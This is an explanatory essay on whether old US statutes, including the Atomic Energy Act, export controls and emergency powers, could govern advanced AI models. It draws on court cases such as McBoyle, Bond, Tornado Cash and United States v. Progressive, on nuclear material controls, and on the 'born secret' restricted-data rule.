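# Can Existing Law Reach Advanced AI? Nuclear, Malware and Export Controls as Precedents

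## How can an old statute cover a new technology?

Governments control dangerous technology mostly through laws that name particular things or conduct, such as nuclear material, weapons, the export of listed goods, or breaking into a computer. Congress wrote the main American statutes of this kind between 1946 and 1986, with bombs, arms sales, hostile governments and early computer hackers in mind. It has passed no general law that licenses the making or release of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Officials who want to restrict AI must therefore ask for new legislation or find authority in existing law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it applied export rules to two models built by Anthropic. However dangerous a technology is, officials can restrict it only under a law that a legislature enacted, often for another purpose, and judges decide how far the wording of that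 law reaches.

### Models, weights and ways of releasing them

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer chooses a general design, called the architecture, and then trains the model by running it on enormous quantities of text, images and other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the output. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) uses the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad, unlabelled data and can then carry out many general tasks, such as producing text and images or holding a conversation. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. Frontier models are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military or harmful uses. For example, skill at finding software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them.

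Anyone who has a model's weights, knows its architecture and has enough computing power can run it. The weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Developers make models available in two main ways. With hosted access, customers send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, as ChatGPT users do. The weights stay with the developer, who can monitor use, refuse requests or close accounts. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall the copies.

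Much of the legal argument about AI comes from this difference. Rules on transferring a controlled item are hard to apply to hosted access, because the customer receives answers but not the weights. An open-weight release is a poor fit for rules on who may receive an item, because the developer has not chosen any recipient. Published research raises a separate difficulty, since a training method can help a stranger build a model without hosted access or released weights.

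### Six kinds of trigger

Each of the statutes has a trigger, the fact that brings it into play. Six kinds occur, and many statutes combine several.

- An object. Under the Atomic Energy Act a person generally needs a licence to possess special nuclear material, which means plutonium, enriched uranium and other material designated under the act.
- An act. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who gain access to computers without authorisation, whatever tool they use.
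- A piece of information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain knowledge about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials is restricted data: it is secret by statute from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.
- An intent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the same toxic chemical is lawful or a chemical weapon depending on the purpose for which somebody holds it.
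- A recipient. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of companies and individuals, and an exporter may need a licence to send them goods that could go freely to somebody else.
- An emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President act once he has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mainly from abroad.

A law's trigger largely determines which parts of AI development it can reach. Laws against acts such as breaking into a computer age fairly well, because the act remains a crime when the intruder uses a new tool. Lists of objects become outdated quickly unless an official has power to add to them. Massey points out that people can adopt open-source software without any transaction, so investment and export restrictions that depend on one miss it. Emergency powers look the most adaptable, since the President decides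 when to declare an emergency, but the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on tariffs showed that the declaration does not add to the actions he may then take.

### The statutes and their dates

| Year | Statute | What Congress had in view | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946, rewritten 1954 | Atomic Energy Act | A government monopoly over nuclear energy; from 1954, private reactors under licence as well | Object and information |
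| 1950 | Defense Production Act | Industrial supply for the Korean War | A need of the national defence, which the President determines; closest to an emergency |
| 1976 | Arms Export Control Act | Sales of weapons and military services abroad | Object, by listing on the United States Munitions List |
| 1977 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Economic measures against foreign threats in peacetime | Emergency |
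| 1986 | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intrusion into government and bank computers | Act |

The table omits the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for the export rules on dual-use goods and software, because only its date is recent. The act continues a line of statutes that began with the Export Control Act of 1949. A 1979 act in that line lapsed in 2001, and for the next seventeen years Presidents used the emergency powers act of 1977 to keep the export regulations in force.

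A statute's date can also mislead because Congress has amended several of these laws. One from 1950 may contain definitions from the 1990s or later. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey from the period when President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, gives the Defense Production Act as an example. The act originally served only purposes directly related to defence industry production, but Congress has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense", so officials can now invoke it for a range of national emergencies. The safest way for an old statute to cover something new is for the legislature to amend it to say so, and the hard cases are those in which it has not.

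### Ordinary words in criminal law

In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a "motor vehicle" under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919. A lower court had convicted McBoyle under the Act of transporting a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. Congress had defined "motor vehicle" to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, so the prosecutors had a reasonable argument from the text, but the Court reversed the conviction. Justice Holmes reasoned that "vehicle" in everyday speech brings to mind something that moves on land, and that people are entitled to fair warning, in language they understand, of what the criminal law forbids.

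Holmes observed that aeroplanes were already well known in 1919, yet nobody had mentioned them in the debates in Congress. It made no difference to him that stealing a plane is as bad as stealing a car, or that Congress would very likely have used broader words had it thought of planes. Congress added aircraft to the act in 1945, fourteen years after the ruling, according to *Motor Vehicle And Aircraft Theft*, a page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors.

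British judges faced the same difficulty with computers. In the mid-1980s Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into Prestel, an early online information service run by British Telecom, using other people's identification numbers and passwords. Britain had no law against hacking, so prosecutors charged the two men under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, which made it a crime to make a "false instrument". The Act's definition of an instrument included discs, tapes and other devices that recorded or stored information electronically. The prosecutors argued that the men had made a false instrument when part of the Prestel computer briefly held the number and password while checking them.

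In *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that logging in to a computer system with someone else's password was not forgery. The forgery statute covered electronic devices, but only if information was recorded or stored on them. Recording and storing imply keeping something for an appreciable time so that it can be retrieved later, and the computer had held the log-in details only for a moment. Lord Lane, who had quashed the convictions in the Court of Appeal, called the prosecution a "Procrustean" attempt to force the facts into an act not designed to fit them. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990. Updating the list of objects in an old law does not help much if the law still describes a different wrong.

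### When the literal words do fit

McBoyle and the two British hackers escaped because the words, fairly read, did not describe what they had done. Carol Anne Bond's conduct did fit the statute used against her. Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned that a friend was pregnant by Bond's husband, and spent several months spreading two toxic chemicals on the woman's car door, letterbox and door handle. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons act of 1998, which Congress had passed to carry out an international treaty. The act defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes, and it exempts peaceful purposes. Bond's chemicals met the definition and her purpose was not peaceful.

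In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices nevertheless sided with Bond. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six, declined to read the act literally. The prosecutors' reading would have turned household poisonings across the country into federal chemical weapons offences. The Constitution leaves such crimes to the states, and he wanted a clear indication that Congress had meant to change that. He also gave weight to the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", the term the act defines, because no ordinary speaker would use it for what Bond did. Justice Scalia thought this was rewriting the statute. In his view, the act plainly covered Bond, and the Court should have held that Congress had no power to pass it in that form.

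Scalia's objection has force, since a definition is meant to replace ordinary meaning. But later courts have to reckon with the majority's method, which bears directly on technologies with many uses. A definition that covers every harmful chemical also covers many things nobody regards as weapons, and prosecutors who rely on its full breadth invite a judge to look for a limit. They would be in much the same position if they argued that an AI model, which can also give useful advice on chemistry, was part of a weapon.

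### Deference after *Loper Bright*

Officials sometimes stretch a statute through criminal prosecution, but with technology they more often do it through regulation. An agency defines a word in its governing statute and applies the definition to something new. For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even when the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best.

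Agencies keep some latitude after *Loper Bright*. Congress may expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or may use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases, courts check that the agency has stayed within the authority Congress gave it. An agency with explicit power to decide what goes on a list is therefore in a much stronger position than one that has to argue that an old statutory term covers a new technology.

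Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, applied the new approach to software that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a set of programs called smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Users deposit cryptocurrency in a common pool and withdraw it to a different address, which makes the payment hard to trace. Some users want privacy, like the plaintiff who gave money to Ukraine and feared Russian hackers. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, also used it to launder stolen funds. In 2020 the developers held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants in which they irreversibly gave up control of at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools. Since then no one has been able to alter, remove or switch off that code.

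In 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the President to block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Six users sued, and the appeal depended on the meaning of "property", which the act does not define. Judge Willett consulted dictionaries from around 1977 and found that property is something that can be owned, with a right to exclude other people from it. He concluded that Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools were not property, because nobody owns them or can keep anyone out of them. The sanctions had also failed to stop the North Koreans, because the code kept running.

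The Treasury's own regulation defined property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever". Willett read these terms in light of the rest of the list, where everything else, from bank deposits to patents, is something a person can own. He also reasoned that a contract needs two parties, and there is no second party behind the pools. The trial judge had compared the software to a vending machine, which makes an offer to whoever walks past, but Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He considered the code a tool for providing a service, not a service itself. He conceded that his reading left real dangers outside the sanctions power and that the act was older than the modern internet, but said it was for Congress to close the gap. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024)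 reports that the decision was received as a win for open-source technology.

The holding binds only the courts of the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) and covers only code that nobody can change. Willett accepted that a smart contract with an operator could be owned. Published model weights resemble the Tornado Cash pools in that the publisher cannot withdraw them. But every copy sits on a machine that belongs to somebody, and the developer often keeps legal rights through a licence, so a judge could probably find an owner for the weights, though Willett found none for the pools. A hosted model is even less like the pools, because its developer can shut it down.

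### Tariffs and the major questions doctrine

A much larger dispute over the same 1977 act reached the Supreme Court. In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner, at one point bringing the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. The act lets the President investigate, block, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit a range of transactions, including importation and exportation. To justify the tariffs, the government's lawyers relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the statute.

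In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. In part of his reasoning, Chief Justice Roberts read the text in the ordinary way, as Willett had, and used the same 1979 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*. "Regulate" covers much of what governments do, but the government's lawyers could not find one statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The act covers exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would have made the act partly unconstitutional. If "regulate" meant everything, the act's other eight verbs would also be redundant. The dissenters argued that a President who may ban imports altogether must be allowed the milder step of charging tariffs on them. Roberts answered that a tariff raises revenue, so it does not fall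 within the range of powers from compelling imports to prohibiting them.

He also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency, or here the President, to have clear authorisation from Congress, rather than vague or general words, to decide matters of great economic or political weight. The Court has used it mainly to reject new uses of old powers. It refused to read a power to ensure safe working conditions as authority for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people, or a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules as authority to cancel $430 billion of debt. In each case the words could have borne the government's meaning, but the justices also considered how much power that reading would confer, whether anyone had claimed it before, and whether Congress would have handed over so large a decision in passing. On tariffs, all three considerations weighed against the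 President's reading. No President had found the power in the act in nearly fifty years, and the government put the value of the resulting trade deals at up to $15 trillion.

The doctrine's standing after this ruling is less clear. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the sections that rely on it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by what they regarded as normal interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Gorsuch teased them, pointing out that they had read broad grants of power to agencies as expansively as possible in earlier cases, and that "regulate" is about as broad as a word can be. Justice Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would not have applied the doctrine to a statute about foreign affairs.

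That last disagreement matters more for AI than the tariffs do. Roberts rejected exceptions for both emergencies and foreign affairs, but he rejected the foreign affairs exception specifically because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose tariffs in peacetime. He left other powers that touch on foreign affairs undecided, and expressly declined to say how far the power to regulate imports extends. An order that stops the export of something relies on a verb in the statute and doesn't claim a power to tax. Its lawyers would still have to show that the thing in question falls within the act, but they would start with a stronger case than the defenders of the tariffs did.

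### An old law that stretched

Broad wording can still work. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, whose relevant provisions date from the 1960s and 1970s. The act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for "any air pollutant" from new cars that in its judgment may endanger public health or welfare. It defined the term to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the outside air, which covers carbon dioxide. Justice Stevens wrote that the members of Congress who drafted the provision might not have known that burning fuel could warm the planet, but they understood that a law without flexibility would soon be obsolete and chose broad words for that reason.

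In *McBoyle* the Court excluded aeroplanes, though they were familiar in 1919, but here it included greenhouse gases, though climate change was obscure when Congress legislated. Foresight therefore cannot be the test. Congress had defined air pollutants by what they are and where they go, whereas Holmes read the definition of motor vehicles in light of what people ordinarily pictured as a "vehicle". The consequences also differed. Nobody faced prison for misreading "air pollutant", and the EPA already set emission standards for cars. The agency, which did not want the power, had cited an earlier case in which the Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Stevens replied that regulating tobacco would have led to a ban, while regulating greenhouse gases would lead to ordinary engine standards.

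Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the majority read the definition too broadly, since its reading would make a Frisbee an air pollutant. He would have deferred to the EPA's narrower view. After *Loper Bright*, courts no longer owe agencies that deference, whether an agency claims a power or disclaims it.

The same statute also limited this success. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Court refused to let greenhouse gas emissions alone bring factories and other buildings under the act's permit system, because the system would then have covered millions of small sources. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), one of the leading major questions cases, it held that the agency could not use its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" to move the country's electricity supply away from coal. Across the three cases, the Court let the agency regulate the same new substance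 in a familiar way but stopped it from using that authority for a different and much larger kind of regulation.

For AI, it therefore matters whether only the technology is new or the government's power over it is new too. If Congress has told officials to decide which goods and software need an export licence, they can add an unprecedented item without claiming a new kind of power. A rule requiring federal approval to train a large model in the United States would involve both a new technology and a new power, and would affect an industry of enormous value. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restrictions on dangerous models, concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that the major questions doctrine and the rest of administrative law would require new legislation before an agency could run such a scheme. The Institute for Law & AI considered whether existing powers could support a full system for tracking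 and licensing AI hardware, models and their release. Its short answer was "no", though it also listed eleven partial answers, each of which depends on the details of a statute written for another purpose.

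## How does nuclear law control materials and knowledge?

Congress has written a full licensing system for a single dangerous technology once, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act regulates nuclear material, the plants that make and use it, American help to foreign programmes, and information about all of these. Controlling material is effective because a fission bomb, which gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, needs kilograms of plutonium or of uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a government has to make it in a reactor and separate it chemically from the used fuel. Uranium ore is common, but only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and raising that share, which is called enrichment, takes specialised plants. Whoever controls the material and the plants can therefore stop someone who has solved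 every other problem in building a bomb.

### Licences for material and plants

In Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the act defines special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything artificially enriched with these. The regulator, originally the Atomic Energy Commission, can add to the list. Congress abolished that commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now licenses civilian material and plants, while the Department of Energy runs the weapons programme and guards its secrets.

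Under the U.S. Code, the regulator may designate a new material only after finding that it can release substantial quantities of atomic energy and that the designation serves the common defence and security. The President must agree in writing. The decision then goes to the energy committees of Congress and normally takes effect only after thirty days in which Congress is in session. Officials can therefore add materials without new legislation, but only the kind Congress had in mind in 1954. They could not add a substance that cannot release atomic energy, however dangerous it is.

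Nobody may own, possess, receive, transfer, import or export special nuclear material without a licence. Until 1964 the government owned all such material in the country, and private firms could only hold it. The regulator sets minimum criteria for licences according to the material's physical form, quantity and intended use. It can exempt harmless quantities and must refuse a licence that would endanger defence, security or public safety. The terms of every licence must also prevent any user from building an atomic weapon, and the government keeps a right to take the material back.

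Plants need their own licences. Congress defined a production facility by its capability, as equipment that the regulator has found able to produce special nuclear material in quantities that matter to national defence, or in a way that affects public health. The definition also covers important components made especially for such equipment, so a firm cannot avoid the licence by dealing in parts.

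The U.S. Code makes it a crime for anyone, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly help develop, make, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon, except in the government's own military programme. The ban covers devices that use atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, so it excludes reactors. In 2004 Congress extended the ban to cover participation in development and conduct abroad, and replaced an ordinary maximum of 10 years in prison with a minimum of 25. The minimum rises to 30 years for an offender who uses a weapon or threatens to, and the sentence is life if anyone dies.

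### Help to foreign programmes

An American engineer could greatly help a foreign bomb programme without shipping any material. Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act therefore makes it unlawful to "directly or indirectly engage or participate in the development or production" of special nuclear material abroad without authority. A formal cooperation agreement between the two governments can provide that authority. Otherwise, the Secretary of Energy must determine that the activity will not harm American interests, with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Commerce and Defense Departments. A wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation.

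The Department of Energy applies section 57b through Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers technology and advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and material. The department publishes a list of generally authorised destinations. A company can give a listed country ordinary civil reactor help without individual permission, but it must report the work. It needs specific authorisation to help an unlisted country, or to help any country with enrichment or reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel). Part 810 does not apply to publicly available information or the results of fundamental research, so an engineer may publish a finding that she could not privately give to a foreign plant.

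Since 2015 Congress has required the department to notify it before authorising transfers of the most sensitive civil technology to certain countries. In 2024 it ordered officials to review the list of generally authorised destinations within a year, and at least every five years after that. The control depends on the recipient, and the department has to keep its judgement of each one up to date.

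### Treaty, inspectors and suppliers

The 1946 act rested on the belief that helping a country build reactors meant helping it build bombs. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Congress gave up that belief in 1954. It wanted American industry to sell reactors, and President Eisenhower had promised in his Atoms for Peace speech to share civil nuclear technology. The new act supported foreign reactors and relied on safeguards to stop governments from diverting nuclear material to weapons. Quist adds that this meant accepting the risk that some would divert it anyway.

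Governments then founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and opened the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967. These states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons and to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material, but they keep the right to civil nuclear energy.

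Safeguards are largely a form of accounting. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check this declaration against their own measurements, relying on seals and cameras between visits. To decide how much missing material should cause alarm, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in processing. The agency also sets a target for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to convert the material into bomb components.

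| Material | Significant quantity | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated; three months if still in used fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 | One month if unused |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 | One year |

About three and a half tonnes of natural uranium contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but a plant would need more natural uranium than that because it never extracts all of the uranium-235. The plutonium figure is less cautious than it looks. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about six kilograms, so a skilled designer could build a weapon with less than the amount that triggers the agency's concern.

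Iraq exposed a larger weakness. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly inspected its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at the nuclear centre they had been visiting. The accounts had been in order, but they covered only what Iraq had declared. Iraqi buyers had also equipped the programme with machinery from Western companies, much of it with ordinary industrial uses.

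After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on guidelines for reactors and other specifically nuclear goods. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods, including precision machine tools, high-strength steels and electrical equipment suitable for enrichment plants. Members agreed to require licences for these goods and to refuse licences where there was an unacceptable risk of diversion to a weapons programme. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government enforces them through its own law. The United States does this mostly through the Commerce Department's export regulations. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work, but only in states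 that accept it.

### Restricted data

Scientists began keeping nuclear secrets before any law required it. Early in 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia University, started urging colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back papers on uranium fission. His first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the French group. Officials declined to impose controls themselves, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral told the scientists to apply whatever censorship they thought necessary. By June, Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, had persuaded the American research establishment to send such papers to a committee before publication.

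Quist thinks the most important paper American scientists withheld was a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons. This property makes graphite an excellent moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they cause further fissions. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had read the American result. This can't be proved, but the episode is one of the stronger cases for secrecy.

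After the war, Senator McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress could not find a workable line between the two, and news of Soviet espionage in early 1946 made its members more cautious, so they controlled nearly everything. The present definition of restricted data, from 1954, covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. It leaves out only what the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition has no exception for data that comes from a private inventor or a foreign scientist, or that somebody worked out from a textbook, and lawyers now ask what it might mean for the output of an AI model.

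Specialists call restricted data "born secret" or "born classified" because, unlike a military plan, it is secret without an official having to decide so. Quist points out the strange result that a private researcher could generate restricted data and then have no right to keep it, because she lacks a security clearance. The act does not forbid her to make the discovery, but it forbids her to share it without authorisation.

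The government has applied the act less strictly than it is written. Under regulations from 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify privately produced information as restricted data, by a personal decision in writing. A Secretary first did so in June 2001, for a laser method of enriching uranium called SILEX. The regulations also direct officials not to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. Quist doubts that the act allows this discretion, because Congress's definition itself makes the information secret and officials can only lift that secrecy.

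Congress also loosened the rules for declassifying restricted data. In 1946 the Commission could publish data only if doing so would not adversely affect the common defence and security. From 1954 the test was whether publication posed an "undue risk", which left room to weigh benefits, and much reactor science became public. In 1955 the Commission also began issuing access permits so that companies could use restricted data for civil purposes. A separate category called formerly restricted data, which is still secret despite its name, lets military personnel with ordinary clearances handle information about the use of weapons. For decades, data moved into this category could not be returned to the stricter one. The Federation of American Scientists reported in *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* that Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress in 2011 for power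 to return some design information to the stricter category. Congress granted it in 2013.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who discloses restricted data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. A person who discloses it with only "reason to believe" that it will be used that way faces up to ten years, even if they obtained it lawfully. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against someone who is about to violate the act.

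The government has rarely needed these powers, because most people complied when officials asked. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to passages in a *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb project. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and all four stopped.

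### *United States v. Progressive*

In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was about to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance. Morland had used open sources and interviews to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. He and the editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The government sued. According to Quist, this is the only time it has gone to court over restricted data against a private party who refused to comply.

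In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Wisconsin, had to decide whether the government could stop a magazine from printing what a writer had found without access to secrets. The government conceded that some of the information was public. It argued that it could still classify public information if the compiled material threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country, and that the danger here came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the data and that other countries already had it or could get it.

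Bethe now gave evidence for the government. He stated that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew it. Warren accepted this because he had found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature. He also gave weight to the skill needed to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He recalled that the British physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, though not everyone who saw the picture could have done so.

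Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because making a hydrogen bomb took a large, sophisticated industry and a team of able scientists. He worried that it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by avoiding dead ends. French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and about a year had passed before anyone noticed. Twenty-six years after the first American success, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, and Warren thought a delay could matter a great deal with a weapon of this kind.

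The judge decided the case by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would infringe press freedom, which a later court could repair. Wrongly allowing it might open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would be irreversible. He compared the article's technical passages to troop movements in wartime, the classic example of something a government may stop a newspaper from printing. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history.

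Warren also had to find that the law covered magazines. Congress had made it an offence to communicate, transmit or disclose restricted data. The law did not mention publishing, but Warren held that these words included it. An article in the New York Law Journal disputes that reading. National security statutes usually distinguish "communicate" from "publish", and the government had failed to equate the two in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The criticism is strong because the injunction depended on reading into the law a word that Congress could easily have added.

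In June, the magazine's lawyers presented new evidence against the injunction. Two secret weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, for years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine had also published articles that touched on the same ideas. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin nevertheless kept the injunction in place. Warren ruled that the mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, and that the press articles were vague and speculative while Morland's was accurate and complete. He acknowledged that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had already read the reports.

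The lawsuit itself had made the secret easier to find, because the government's case confirmed Morland's account, which readers could not otherwise have known was right. Others set out to show that the information was accessible. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, described the design. The government dropped the case the next day, while the magazine's appeal was pending. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *United States v. Progressive Inc.* records that *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979. Because publication had made the dispute moot, no higher court decided whether the rule of born secrecy can bind a private author, or whether it is consistent with free speech.

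### Scarce material and secrecy compared

Three years before the injunction, a student made a similar point about ordinary fission bombs. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a term paper under the physicist Freeman Dyson that used public sources to design a plutonium bomb. In the popular version, he built an atomic bomb in his room from library books, but he had no plutonium and nobody built or tested the design, so the claim that it would have worked remains unproven. The episode is evidence that a bright student could get a long way on paper. We can infer little from it about whether he could have made a bomb, because he did not have to obtain plutonium, the step that nuclear law controls most tightly.

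Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American weapons design laboratories, had tested the same question more carefully in the 1960s. It asked a few young physicists without access to weapons secrets to design a fission bomb from open literature, and by 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Secrecy about basic bomb design was therefore weak protection well before Morland or Phillips began work.

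Countries with weapon designs but without enough nuclear material have not been able to build a bomb. Libya bought both centrifuge equipment and bomb drawings from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but gave up its programme in 2003 without having enriched enough uranium for a weapon. Iraq, with far more scientists and money, had not made enough by 1991 either. Even the countries that succeeded first spent years building reactors or enrichment plants, which other governments could detect, sanction or bomb.

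Secrecy seems to have been most effective when it protected the means of making nuclear material. The withheld graphite measurement concerned reactors, and so the route to plutonium. The Commission's request to the four centrifuge companies concerned a technology that later became the favoured path for new weapons states. The loss of such secrets helped Pakistan, which built its enrichment programme on centrifuge designs that Khan had taken from a contractor in the Netherlands in the 1970s. The definition of restricted data covers the production of special nuclear material as well as weapon design, and the production part probably mattered more than the hydrogen bomb secret over which the government went to court.

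Warren's fear that publication would speed the spread of the hydrogen bomb has little support so far. India was the next country to claim one, in 1998, nineteen years after publication, and outside experts disputed the result. North Korea followed in 2016. Published descriptions may have helped either country, but the long gap suggests that the difficulty lay mainly in material, engineering and testing, as Warren's own remarks about industrial capability implied. Material controls have also failed, in India in 1974 and in Iraq before 1991. In both cases, though, the material or the plant eventually exposed or slowed the programme, whereas a published design could be neither recalled nor traced.

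## Could the Atomic Energy Act apply to AI?

The Atomic Energy Act's ban on sharing restricted data is the part most likely to reach AI, because it covers nuclear information whoever produces it. To convict a developer, prosecutors would have to prove that the information was restricted data, that the developer communicated, transmitted or disclosed it, and that the developer meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or at least had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data that way. The same elements matter for an injunction, which requires that someone is about to violate the Act.

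In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that these words may already cover some AI models and much of what they produce. Their argument is strongest on what counts as restricted data and weakest on what a developer must know.

### A hosted model that describes a weapon

Suppose a user asks a hosted model how to build a nuclear weapon and receives an accurate answer that includes details the government keeps secret. Zhang and Henderson start from the government's theory in the *Progressive* case over Morland's hydrogen bomb article, that public facts can become dangerous when somebody combines them for the first time. Since language models combine public facts all the time, Zhang and Henderson conclude that an answer can be restricted data even if every component came from published text, and they see a "high chance" of liability.

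The point about restricted data follows from the definition, but the definition would cover few answers. The government declassified the general principles of fission weapons long ago, so an encyclopedia-level answer would not be restricted data.

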